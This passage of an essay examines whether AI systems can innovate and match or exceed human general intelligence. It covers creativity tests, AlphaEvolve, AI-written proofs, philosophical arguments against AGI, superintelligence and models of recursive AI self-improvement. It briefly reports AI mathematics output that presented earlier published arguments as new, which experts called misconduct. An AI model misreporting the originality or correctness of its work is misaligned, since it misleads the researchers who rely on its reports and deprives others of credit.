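To test the difference, they gave people and language models problems in which the usual tool was missing. One problem was to draw a circle without a compass, using a ruler, a teapot or a stove. People associate rulers with compasses, but only the teapot would help, because it has a round bottom. In a second task with the same objects, participants chose the one that "goes best" with the compass, and the ruler counted as correct. The models received the problems as text, with the options in all six possible orders. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

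| | Goes best with the usual tool | Would do the job |
|---|---|---|
| 30 adults | 84.9 | 95.7 |
| 42 children aged 3 to 7 | 88.4 | 85.2 |
| GPT-4 | 83.3 | 75.9 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 73.1 | 58.9 |
| Claude | 69.9 | 58.2 |
| FLAN-T5 | 74.8 | 45.7 |
| text-davinci-003 | 59.9 | 8.9 |

Guessing would score 33%. OpenAI's text-davinci-003, from November 2022, did so much worse that it must have systematically favored wrong answers such as the ruler. GPT-4 came out less than four months later and was right three times out of four. It scored clearly below the adults. It also scored 9 points below the children, but the standard error was about 5 points, so that gap could be chance.

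Yiu said at the time that AI "is not an innovator", according to PsyPost's *Kids outsmart leading artificial intelligence models in a simple creativity test*. GPT-4's score was weak evidence for such a firm conclusion, and developers have since replaced all five models. A fair retest would need new objects, because the teapot example was published in 2023 and may be in newer models' training data. It should also ask for open-ended answers, because picking a teapot from a list of three objects is easier than coming up with one.

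A preprint of the same work, *Imitation versus Innovation* (2023), describes a second experiment, with a virtual machine that lights up when certain blocks are placed on it. Four-year-olds worked out which blocks mattered by trying them. Language models given the children's observations as text struggled to reach the same conclusions. This result also looks dated, since GPT-6 Astra can work out the rules of unfamiliar ARC-AGI-3 games by playing them.

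The theory has held up better than the experiments, partly because it includes an exception. Yiu and colleagues accept that reinforcement learning systems, which act and learn from the results, can seek truth in their sense of the phrase. Developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning to train language models, so the exception may cover the products that Gopnik and her colleagues had in mind.

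### Search with a score

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) describe in a paper of the same name, adds testing to imitation in a simple way. An engineer supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes a function that scores the result. The system then repeats four steps:

1. It puts some of the best programs so far into a language model's context.
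2. The model proposes changes.
3. The scoring function runs the changed program.
4. The system stores the program with its score, keeping some that are merely different as well as the best ones.

AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices, which are square tables of numbers, with 48 multiplications. The school method needs 64, and the previous best general method for complex numbers, which Volker Strassen published in 1969, needs 49. The saving compounds for larger matrices because the entries can themselves be matrices. Matrices with $4^k$ rows need $48^k$ multiplications instead of $49^k$, which is about 12% fewer when there are 4,096 rows. AlphaEvolve also attempted more than 50 open problems in mathematics, matching the best known answer in about 75% of them and improving on it in about 20%. Scientific American points to an older DeepMind system, AlphaDev, whose faster sorting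 algorithms are now part of real-world software.

No one had found these methods before, so the training text did not contain them. They show that systems built on language models can innovate. Imitation alone may still not be enough, because AlphaEvolve also tests every proposal. In Boden's terms, finding these methods was exploration, since the engineer chose the problem and defined what counts as better.

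### Are the new proofs correct?

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. It had given the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant, according to *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* (International Business Times). The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) quotes part of the prompt, which told the model to present a full solution even if the problem was "open".

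OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts within a day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects that most of the results are right or fixable, but that some of the proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones.

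His concern is mainly about the proofs without a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had a Lean version. A Lean check is much more reliable than a tired referee, but it shows only that the code proves the statement written in the code. In September OpenAI had published a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid motion always have well-behaved solutions. A team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge then showed that the Lean code did not correspond to the written proof. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), Hansen believes the code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different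 proofs.

The best-examined of the October results concerns the zeta function, which Bernhard Riemann linked to the distribution of prime numbers in 1859. His hypothesis states that all the function's zeros, apart from some well-understood ones, have real part 1/2. If $\Theta$ is the upper limit of the real parts of these zeros, the number of primes below $x$ differs from the standard estimate by at most roughly $x^{\Theta}$, ignoring a slowly growing factor. Mathematicians had been unable to show that $\Theta$ is less than 1, but OpenAI's model proved that it is at most 7/8. For $x = 10^{24}$, that limits the error to about $10^{21}$, while the full hypothesis would limit it to about $10^{12}$. Human experts have worked through this proof but not most of the others, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026).

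On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis that he had developed with Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean. The next day the organisations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified that the code proves the hypothesis as the library states it. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, has yet to decide whether to pay. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians.

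OpenAI's claim of progress on a third famous problem, from quantum physics, is much harder to assess. The company says its model has proved that Yang-Mills theory, which underlies particle physics, rests on sound mathematics, but it has kept the 1,147-page proof private while five physicists examine it.

### How new are the ideas, and whose are they?

Finding a correct proof in the existing literature is useful, but it is not an innovation. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems from the list of the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists them, replied that "open" on the site meant only that he did not know of a solution. GPT-5 had found existing papers that he had missed (The Decoder, *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*).

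Seven months later, in May 2026, an OpenAI model produced an actual proof. It disproved Erdős's 1946 conjecture that among $n$ points in a plane, the number of pairs exactly one unit apart grows only slightly faster than $n$. eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* quotes a mathematician who credits the model with "ingenious ideas". His colleague Jacob Tsimerman had tried to disprove the conjecture and failed.

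In August OpenAI published ten more results, this time by GPT-6 Astra. One shows that some groups, a basic structure in algebra, cannot be closely approximated by simpler ones. Francesco Fournier-Facio of Cambridge was stunned until he traced the crucial step to ideas from two papers of 2016 and 2019. Another result, on packing balls in spaces of 1,000 or more dimensions, relied on an argument that was presented as new, though Stephen Miller and a collaborator had published it in 2016. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* concludes that the model's strength is patience in assembling pieces and not "some profound intellectual leap".

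The contrast is too sharp, though the description may be accurate. Combination is one of Boden's three kinds of creativity, and human mathematicians build careers by combining papers that nobody had connected. Andreas Thom, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, called the result on groups both creative and elementary. Miller's complaint is about credit, which matters a great deal to mathematicians, but the improved estimate for packing balls was new regardless of who should have been cited.

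The Riemann proof could be a better candidate for transformation. In March 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao said that such a proof would probably need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* quotes him and mentions a rival 900-page draft by Alessandro Maria Masullo, who worked without AI. Nobody can yet tell whether Claude's proof contains a new type of mathematics, because nobody has understood all of it. Tao's two alternatives correspond roughly to Boden's transformation and combination, so a proof could meet his expectation through combination, without changing a rule.

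Claude also did not work alone. Techno-Science reports that Alpöge worked with it for about six weeks. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that he chose the approach and Claude developed it further, using some mathematics he had not mastered. OpenAI, by contrast, says it obtained nearly all its October results with a single prompt to a single agent. According to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, Sutherland told reporters to treat such claims as unverified until outsiders can run the model.

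Unpublished work complicates the matter further, because a model can be given ideas that have never appeared in a journal. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, who had been working on Navier-Stokes, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas, which OpenAI denies. In a similar dispute in biology, Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude had helped to discover a new enzyme system. A Copenhagen group then said that it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude, according to The New York Times' *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). If those findings included the decisive observation, Claude was given the idea, even if it was new to everyone else.

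Finding a good question is also part of research. Some of the October problems were very specific or went against what experts believed. Several mathematicians doubt that anyone at OpenAI would have thought of them, and suspect that the model posed them itself, which would be more impressive in some ways than solving them. OpenAI did not answer *Scientific American*'s question about this.

Peter Woit, who teaches mathematics at Columbia, objects in *Slopocalypse* that solving problems was only ever a proxy for new understanding. Mathematicians reward each other for solving problems because, until recently, a person who solved a hard one had nearly always understood something new and could explain it. A model can produce the solution without the explanation. A mathematician writes in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) that a colleague found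 the paper on one of his favourite problems unintelligible. Such a proof still lets others rely on the theorem, but it is less useful than one they can learn from.

### Why a checker helps so much

Suppose that a model has a chance $p$ of finding a valid proof each time it tries. After $N$ independent attempts, the chance that at least one is valid is

$$1 - (1-p)^N.$$

With $p$ at one in a thousand and 5,000 attempts, this comes to more than 99%. A program that checks proofs perfectly will pick out the five or so valid ones. If a judge accepts every valid proof but also 5% of the invalid ones, about 250 bad proofs will pass along with the five good ones, and any accepted proof has only a 2% chance of being right. So the same model's accepted results can be mostly right in one field and mostly wrong in another, depending on the quality of the judge.

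A checker also helps in training, because it can supply millions of reliable scores for reinforcement learning. In February 2026 OpenAI had its model attempt the First Proof challenge, ten research-level problems set by mathematicians. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) says that the correctness of the attempts was hard to establish without expert review. By November the Lean community could certify a 17-million-line proof in a day.

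The formula assumes that the attempts are independent. If all 5,000 follow the same wrong idea, they are little more useful than one. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) found that language models give strikingly similar answers to open-ended requests. The researchers asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and nearly all the answers described time as either a river or a weaver. Models from different companies also gave similar answers, so asking a second company's model helped little. The company Every, quoted by thezvi, found a similar problem in the design work of a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, which had strong design habits but could not vary them.

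AlphaEvolve reduced the problem by storing programs that were different from one another as well as good. A metaphor can't be timed like a program or checked like a proof, so a similar system for poetry would need another way to decide which unusual metaphors to keep.

### Research ideas before and after testing

Research in other fields often lacks a cheap, reliable way to judge new ideas. For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) recruited more than 100 specialists in language technology. Some wrote research proposals, and others rated these alongside proposals by a language model, without knowing who or what had written each one. On a scale of 1 to 10, the model's ideas scored 5.6 for novelty and the specialists' 4.8. However, only about 200 of the 4,000 ideas the model generated were distinct.

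The same three researchers then tested whether the ideas worked. For *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), 43 specialists each spent over 100 hours carrying out a randomly assigned idea, and reviewers rated the results. Scores for the model's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas, which eliminated the model's lead, and the human ideas scored higher on many measures. An idea can seem original on paper because experienced people have already seen why it would fail. Studies that ask judges to rate untested ideas therefore probably overstate how innovative models are.

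Agents can also carry out the research themselves. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) tested agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 on questions from two unpublished machine-learning projects. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had worked on the original questions rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the two projects had a similar outcome. Two cases are a small sample, and stronger models have come out since. GPT-6.2 Astra now leads TasteVal, a benchmark meant to measure taste in choosing experiments, though according to thezvi the test has serious problems and some answers may have leaked.

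These studies fit the pattern in mathematics, but they do not show that checking is the only difference. Research on language technology also depends on experience of what tends to go wrong, and researchers seldom write up their failures. The lack of that experience may limit AI systems as much as the lack of a score.

### Uses that nobody has listed

Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022) argue that a limit of this kind is permanent. Their paper, *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, concerns affordances, which are the things an object lets an agent do. A screwdriver turns screws, but someone could also use it to open a tin of paint, wedge a door or, tied to a stick, spear a fish. Their argument has four premises:

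1. General intelligence includes finding new affordances.
2. Nobody can list all the affordances of an object in advance, or deduce the new ones from the old.
3. An algorithm can only work with categories that its designers have set in advance.
4. Affordances exist only for agents with goals of their own, which algorithms lack.

They conclude that no algorithm can have general intelligence. If they are right, engineers cannot fix the problem with more data or a better design.

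It seems fair to require that a generally intelligent system find new uses for things. But to match people, it only has to find about as many as they do, and most people never find a use that no one has found before.

It is probably also true that nobody could write a complete list of uses for a screwdriver. But a program could print every English sentence of up to 30 words, and the output would describe almost any use that someone can explain briefly. The hard part is picking out the uses that would work. The person who spears a fish has no complete list either. She needs one use that suits her purpose, and she can test it by trying it.

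The claim about preset categories is the most important because it separates algorithms from organisms. It is true of a program that looks up objects in a table of functions. But a language model's fixed units are tokens, which can form descriptions nobody has written before, much as 26 letters can spell a new word. GPT-6 Astra's own shorthand for ARC-AGI-3 games was not on any list its designers had drawn up. Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman could answer that a system that has never held a screwdriver is still only recombining human symbols, but this objection is weaker against a robot that can try things out.

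A more general objection is that if a computer could simulate the physics of a brain in enough detail, an algorithm could do whatever the brain does, including finding new uses for screwdrivers. Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman can avoid this conclusion only by holding, as they do, that no formal model can fully capture an organism. That claim about biology and physics is disputed, and examples of unusual uses for tools do not establish it.

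Language models get their goals from users and from training. Organisms have to keep themselves alive, which gives them goals that nobody assigned. This difference may affect whether a machine would ever look for a spear unprompted, but it matters much less for whether the machine can design one when asked. Most human inventors in companies also work on problems that someone else has set.

### General relativity from the knowledge of 1911

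Demis Hassabis has proposed a test that would remove much of the doubt about whether a model's idea came from its training text. Developers would train a model only on what people knew up to 1911 and see whether it could arrive at general relativity, as Albert Einstein did in 1915.

Many of the pieces of general relativity already existed. Riemann had described curved spaces in 1854, and by 1901 Gregorio Ricci-Curbastro and Tullio Levi-Civita had published the calculus needed to work with such spaces. Einstein had realised in 1907 that a person in free fall feels no weight. He still had to connect these ideas and give up the assumption that gravity is a force acting in flat space, so his theory was both a combination and a transformation.

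The model would even have had something to check its answer against. The point where Mercury comes closest to the Sun shifts by about 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's theory predicts, and astronomers had known this since the nineteenth century. General relativity gives the extra shift per orbit as

$$\Delta\varphi = \frac{6\pi G M}{c^2 a (1-e^2)},$$

where $G$ is the gravitational constant, $M$ the mass of the Sun, $c$ the speed of light, $a$ half the length of the orbit and $e$ a measure of how elongated it is. For Mercury this comes to 0.1035 arcseconds. Over the 415 orbits in a century, it adds up to 43.

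But a system like AlphaEvolve, scored only on how well its formula fits Mercury's orbit, would probably never get to Einstein's theory. In 1894 the astronomer Asaph Hall showed that the unexplained shift in the orbit could be accounted for if gravity weakened with distance to the power 2.00000016 instead of 2. His formula is much easier to find than Einstein's theory and fits the shift just as well. Physicists had reasons to be dissatisfied with it, such as its arbitrary exponent and its conflict with special relativity, but nobody had turned those reasons into a score.

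The test would also be hard to run. A group based at the University of Zurich trained Ranke-4B on about 80 billion tokens of text from no later than 1913, while Qwen3 was trained on about 450 times as many tokens. A model trained on so little might fail because it was poor at physics in general. The testers would also know the answer and could give away much of the discovery, for example with a prompt that suggested treating gravity as geometry.

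Success without such hints would be very strong evidence that a language model can change the rules of a field. A failure would be much harder to interpret, because thousands of physicists had access to the same knowledge in 1911 and only Einstein found the theory, with David Hilbert close behind after hearing him lecture. A model that failed might still be as inventive as nearly all of those physicists.

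## Whether machines could match and exceed human general intelligence

Even if a model trained on the knowledge of 1911 failed to find general relativity, a better machine might succeed. The main reason to think so is that Einstein's brain, a physical object, found it.

### The argument from the brain

The philosopher David Chalmers gave a well-known version of this argument in 2010. Adapted to AGI as defined here, it has three steps:

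1. The brain is a physical system, and it produces general intelligence.
2. A machine could do what the brain does, by simulating it or by performing the same functions in some other way.
3. A machine that did so would match people across cognitive tasks.

Someone who believes in an immaterial soul could reject step 1. But the soul would then have to affect what people say and write, and neuroscientists have found no neurons that fire without a physical cause.

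Step 3 is more plausible than it may look. A simulated storm leaves nobody wet, as the philosopher John Searle pointed out, but a simulated pocket calculator still gives the right sum. Cognitive tasks are more like sums, so a machine might do them even if it lacked understanding or consciousness.

Most critics therefore dispute step 2. Step 2 claims only that such a machine is possible, and knowing how to build one is much harder. Biologists mapped the 302 neurons of the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* in 1986, but no simulation yet reproduces everything the worm does, and a human brain has about 86 billion neurons. If AGI arrives soon, it will almost certainly perform the brain's functions in a different way.

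### Gödel's theorem

In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved that no set of mechanical rules can prove every mathematical truth without contradicting itself. Let $F$ be any set of axioms and rules that a computer could apply. Suppose $F$ includes basic arithmetic and never contradicts itself. Gödel showed how to construct a sentence $G_F$ that amounts to "$F$ cannot prove this sentence". If $F$ proved it, $F$ would contradict itself. So $F$ does not prove it, which means the sentence is true.

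The philosopher John Lucas argued in 1961 that this separates minds from machines. A machine that produces theorems follows some $F$, so it can never prove $G_F$, but a mathematician can see that $G_F$ is true. The physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and concluded that the brain must use some physical process that no computer can simulate. Penrose therefore accepts step 1 but denies that simulation could achieve step 2.

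The trouble is that Gödel's theorem establishes only a conditional,

$$\text{if } F \text{ is consistent, then } G_F,$$

and $F$ can prove that conditional too. To get from there to $G_F$, the mathematician has to know that $F$ is consistent. Hilary Putnam made this objection in 1960, before Lucas had published. For a short list of axioms the mathematician may be confident, but a system that captured everything a person can do in mathematics would be far too complicated to check. People also misjudge short lists. Gottlob Frege thought his axioms for arithmetic were sound until Bertrand Russell sent him a contradiction in 1902.

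People have blind spots of the same kind. Lucas cannot consistently assert the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence", though everyone else can see that it is true, and nobody concludes from this that he lacked general intelligence.

The argument also applies only to machines that never assert anything false. Language models make mistakes and sometimes correct them, as mathematicians do. Alan Turing said in 1947 that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent".

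Penrose's argument still requires a process in the brain that computers cannot simulate. He and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff proposed that this process involves quantum effects in microtubules, tiny tubes inside cells. Max Tegmark calculated in 2000 that such quantum states would collapse within about $10^{-13}$ seconds, while a neuron takes about a thousandth of a second to fire. Hameroff disputes the assumptions behind that figure. Even if he and Penrose are right, engineers might build a device that uses the same physics, so the argument would rule out digital computers but not every machine.

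### Can a computer model a complex system?

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith challenge step 2 more broadly in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022). They argue that human intelligence is a capability of a complex system, the brain and body together. Complex systems keep changing, draw energy from outside, behave differently in different surroundings and magnify tiny differences. Landgrebe and Smith say that no mathematical model can adequately predict such a system, and that computers can run only mathematical models. They conclude that AGI is impossible. Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman reach a similar conclusion by considering the uses of a screwdriver.

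The weather is a complex system in this sense. If a small error in a forecast doubles every two days, it grows 128-fold in two weeks, so nobody can say whether it will rain on a particular afternoon next month. The same forecasting program will still simulate a realistic afternoon. Similarly, to be as capable as Einstein, a machine only needs to produce ideas as good as his, without predicting what he would have said on a given day.

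Landgrebe and Smith have a better argument about training data, which is that the data come from the past while people keep changing how they talk and work, so the patterns a model has learned may stop holding. This is a real problem for models with fixed weights and a reason to want continual learning, but it doesn't show that continual learning is impossible.

They also predicted that machines would never master conversation. GPT-4.5's success in the San Diego Turing test counts against this prediction, though the test conversations lasted only five minutes.

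### A claimed proof that learning from people is intractable

van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, accept that thinking may be a form of computation. Their target is the idea that engineers could get a human-like machine by training it on examples of human behaviour. They claim to prove that this is intractable, which means that the time and data required grow so fast with the complexity of the situations that nobody could ever supply them.

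They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has advantages no real company has. Her data contain no errors, and she can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. She draws pairs $(s, b)$ from a distribution $D$, where $s$ is a situation and $b$ is something a person might do in it. She has to find a program $A$, no longer than some limit, such that

$$\Pr_{s \sim D_n}\big[A(s) \in B_s\big] \;\ge\; \frac{|B_s|}{|B|} + \epsilon(n).$$

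- $B$ is the set of all possible behaviours, and $B_s$ contains those that people might show in situation $s$.
- $|B_s|/|B|$ is therefore the chance of doing something human-like by picking a behaviour at random.
- $n$ is the length of the description of a situation.
- $\epsilon(n)$ is the required improvement over chance. It may shrink as situations get more complex, but no faster than $1/n^d$ for some fixed $d$.

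This standard is extremely low. If people might do any of 10 things out of 1,000, a random choice would match them 1% of the time, and Ingenia needs only slightly more than that. She also doesn't have to succeed every time she trains a program.

The proof relies on a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. The solver receives strings of bits, each labelled 0 or 1, with a guarantee that either a short, fast program predicts every label correctly or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The solver must say which is true. Shuichi Hirahara's 2022 work implies that this puzzle is intractable, given the usual assumption that the hardest problems in the class NP have no fast solution.

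If Ingenia had a fast learning method, the solver could give it the labelled strings and test the resulting program on new ones. If the program beat chance, the labels would have to be predictable, and if repeated attempts failed, they would almost certainly be unpredictable. That would solve the puzzle quickly, which is impossible, so the learning method cannot exist. van Rooij and colleagues infer that any AI system built in the near future is "at best" a decoy, which will look human until someone tests it rigorously.

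Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, disputes the proof's assumption that $D$ may be any distribution from which a computer can draw samples quickly. The claim about AGI concerns only the distribution that human beings produce, but the proof requires Ingenia's method to work on the labelled strings of an arbitrary puzzle as well. The method might fail on the puzzle and still succeed on human behaviour, without any contradiction.

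A computer can easily label strings with a cryptographic function, but as far as anyone knows, no learner could predict the labels in a reasonable time. Human behaviour has much more structure. For example, a person's chess moves nearly always obey the rules of chess, which rules out most distributions.

Guerzhoy shows how much the assumption matters by applying the proof to image classification. If $s$ is a photograph and $b$ is the name of what it shows, every step still holds, and the conclusion is that no machine can learn to classify the photographs in ImageNet, but neural networks have done that since 2012. The argument would also imply that no machine can learn to tell dark pictures from bright ones. Like the No Free Lunch theorem, it concerns arbitrary problems, and a learner with a suitable bias may do well on the actual problem.

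Someone could try to repair the proof by finding human behaviour that really is unlearnable. For example, people can encrypt a message by hand with a secret key, and no learner could predict the result without the key. But a person who had never seen the key couldn't predict it either, so this failure would not show that the machine lacks an ability people have. Guerzhoy claims only that nobody has proved AGI unlearnable, not that it is learnable.

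Even a sound theorem would apply only to machines that behave like people, which an AGI does not have to do. A chess program, for example, can win every game with moves no human would play.

None of these objections refutes premise 1, that machines can have general intelligence. But the argument from the brain does not favour language models over any other design, so it does not support predictions that current models will achieve general intelligence.

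### Faster, more numerous or better

Premise 2 was that machines can exceed human intelligence. AISafety.info, an introductory website on AI safety, argues that humans were only the first generally intelligent system that worked, so there is little reason to expect that evolution found the best possible design. For example, the human brain is limited in size because a baby's head has to fit through the birth canal, but a computer can be as large as a warehouse.

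Nick Bostrom distinguished three ways to exceed people in his book *Superintelligence* (2014).

**Speed superintelligence** can do whatever a human mind can, but much faster. Nerve signals travel at no more than about 120 metres per second, while electronic signals travel well over a million times as fast. AISafety.info notes that a computer with this advantage and a million times the computing power could finish a calculation in a millionth of the time. At that rate, an eight-hour day would contain about 900 years of thought. Language models have a much smaller speed advantage in practice. A model that generates 100 tokens a second writes about 70 words a second, while a person speaks two or three. Machines can also be slower than people. In the Ember-0 tests, a robot controlled by GPT-6.2 Astra waited about ten seconds for each decision.

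**Collective superintelligence** consists of many smaller minds that together greatly outperform any existing organisation. This is where copying matters. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six arithmetic operations per weight for each token, and generating a token takes two. The computation needed to train a model on 36 trillion tokens could therefore generate 108 trillion. If training took 100 days, the same chips could produce

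$$\frac{108 \times 10^{12}}{100 \times 86{,}400} \approx 12.5 \text{ million tokens per second},$$

enough for 125,000 copies at 100 tokens a second each. Chips work less efficiently when they generate text, so the real number may be several times lower, but a company that has just trained a model can still put the equivalent of a large workforce to work immediately. The copies also tend to make the same mistakes, as the answers about time and rivers showed, so 125,000 of them are worth much less than that many independent experts.

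**Quality superintelligence** is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter. Bostrom compares the difference to that between humans and other animals. No number of chimpanzees would draft a contract, however long they had. This is the most speculative of the three because it is hard to say what the equivalent step beyond humans would be.

Machines have two further advantages that could help with all of these. They can keep a million tokens in view at once, whereas people can hold only about four unrelated items in mind. Developers can also save a system, edit it, test the result and return to the old version if the new one is worse, which no surgeon can do with a brain. Editing is limited because researchers understand little of what individual weights do, but they can still make improvements by trial and error.

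If AGI is software, premise 2 follows fairly easily from premise 1. A company wouldn't need a new idea to exceed the human level, only enough chips to run the program faster or in more copies, though this might be too expensive at first. Some tasks also limit how far a machine could outperform people. A careful child can already play noughts and crosses perfectly, and a medical trial that follows patients for five years takes five years however fast the analyst thinks.

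### Good's explosion and Chollet's reply

Good's intelligence explosion would be a much larger step. He wrote in 1965 that it would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design machines better than people can, but his argument leaves out how hard the next improvement is. For example, a machine might be 10% better at designing machines, but the next improvement might be 20% harder to make.

Chollet pressed this point in his 2017 essay *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*, arguing that intelligence depends on its surroundings. A human brain in an octopus's body might not survive long on the seabed, because it developed to work with hands, language and other people. He also argued that most of what makes people capable lies outside their heads, in books, tools and institutions, so improving one brain would not increase overall capability much. Finally, he argued that self-improving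 systems already exist and improve without explosive growth. Science produces better instruments and methods for doing science, yet it has progressed at a roughly steady rate even though the number of scientists has grown enormously.

Human intelligence does depend on surroundings, but this does little to protect people from being surpassed, since an AI system can use the same books and tools. Surroundings are also not enough on their own, since chimpanzees raised in human homes had much the same surroundings as children but did not learn to read novels.

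Economists have confirmed that progress gets harder. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found in 2020 that doubling the number of transistors on a chip took about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The usual answer is that those researchers had the same kind of brain as their predecessors, whereas in an intelligence explosion the researchers would improve. The outcome would then depend on whether they improved faster than the problems got harder.

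### Feedback above and below the threshold

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, expresses that comparison as a single number,

$$R = \frac{\chi\, a}{\sigma}.$$

Here $a$ is how much one more unit of AI capability could raise the productivity of AI research, $\chi$ is the fraction of that gain left after testing, approval and other delays on the way to the next model, and $\sigma$ is how much harder further progress becomes with each unit. The number works like the reproduction number of an epidemic. If it is above 1, a small gain leads to larger gains later, and if it is below 1, the effect of the gain dies away.

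Suppose two laboratories each have a lucky month that puts them one unit ahead of where they would otherwise have been. Their models are equally good and their problems equally hard, but laboratory B wastes less of what its AI systems produce. The numbers are invented, and the table assumes that research is fast compared with the time it takes to release a new model.

| | Laboratory A | Laboratory B |
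|---|---|---|
| Possible gain in productivity, $a$ | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Fraction that survives, $\chi$ | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Increase in difficulty, $\sigma$ | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| **Reproduction number, $R$** | **0.8** | **1.2** |
| Lead after 1 cycle | 0.80 | 1.20 |
| Lead after 5 cycles | 0.33 | 2.49 |
| Lead after 10 cycles | 0.11 | 6.19 |

The effect of A's lucky month soon fades to almost nothing, while the effect of B's keeps growing. A may still progress very quickly because it keeps hiring people and buying chips, so fast progress is not evidence that $R$ is above 1. B can also look unremarkable for a long time because, at six months per cycle, its lead takes almost two years to double.

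B's acceleration may not last either. If its problems become harder and $\sigma$ rises to 0.2, $R$ falls to 0.75 and the feedback starts to fade. Burtsev shows that the feedback must fade within any approach that has a finite limit, unless the gain from AI grows without bound. A scientific breakthrough could move the limit, however.

Two laboratories can also cross the threshold together even if neither would alone. If each has an $R$ of 0.7 on its own and gains 0.5 from the other's published papers and former employees, their combined $R$ is 1.2. A regulator who examined each company separately would miss this combined effect.

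### How much AI research have machines taken over?

AI companies used their own products far more in 2026 than before. Claude now writes over 80% of the code that Anthropic adds to its codebase, and the company's engineers ship about eight times as much code per quarter as they did before 2025, according to Fortune (2026). At OpenAI, the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rose from almost nothing in February to roughly $600 in late August, according to a company chart reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison (2026).

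Much of the eightfold increase in code may be code nobody would previously have bothered to write, so it does not establish an eightfold increase in progress. Two of Anthropic's measures relate more directly to research. Its staff estimated that Claude Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. The company also compared Claude's decisions about AI research with those of human researchers. Mythos Preview's were better 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the models of 2025. Both figures come from Anthropic, which benefits if people believe them.

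METR has tested AI agents on a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard in the least time. People had already made the training 33 times faster over 82 steps. According to The Decoder, METR estimated very roughly that each further 1% improvement took about 16 hours of human work and cost $2,500. METR then gave six AI models budgets of up to $10,000, enough to pay people for a 4% improvement at that rate. The models made only small contributions.

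They had started from a program that people had already optimised heavily, which may explain the result. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples but can reach only the low branches. If they are right, agents will make rapid progress on a neglected program and then stall, so counting their early successes will overstate what they can do later.

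Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, have tried to estimate the strength of the whole loop. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI progress speeds up without any growth in staff or computing power. In their model this requires

$$\underbrace{\text{return to research}}_{\approx\, 1} \times \underbrace{\text{extra research per unit of capability}}_{\text{unknown}} \times \underbrace{\text{capability from better algorithms}}_{\approx\, 6.5} > 1.$$

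The return to research is about 1 because research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both roughly tripled each year. The analysis measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Multiplying computing power by about 2.7 adds 6.5 points to the index, and the analysis assumes that an equal improvement in algorithms does the same. The unknown term must therefore exceed $1/6.5$, or about 15% more research for each point on the index.

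To estimate the actual figure, they took Anthropic's fourfold gain at face value and assumed that AI had given researchers no benefit in February 2025. The index rose by 16 points from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released that month, to Claude Opus 4.8. A fourfold gain over 16 points is

$$4^{1/16} - 1 \approx 9\%$$

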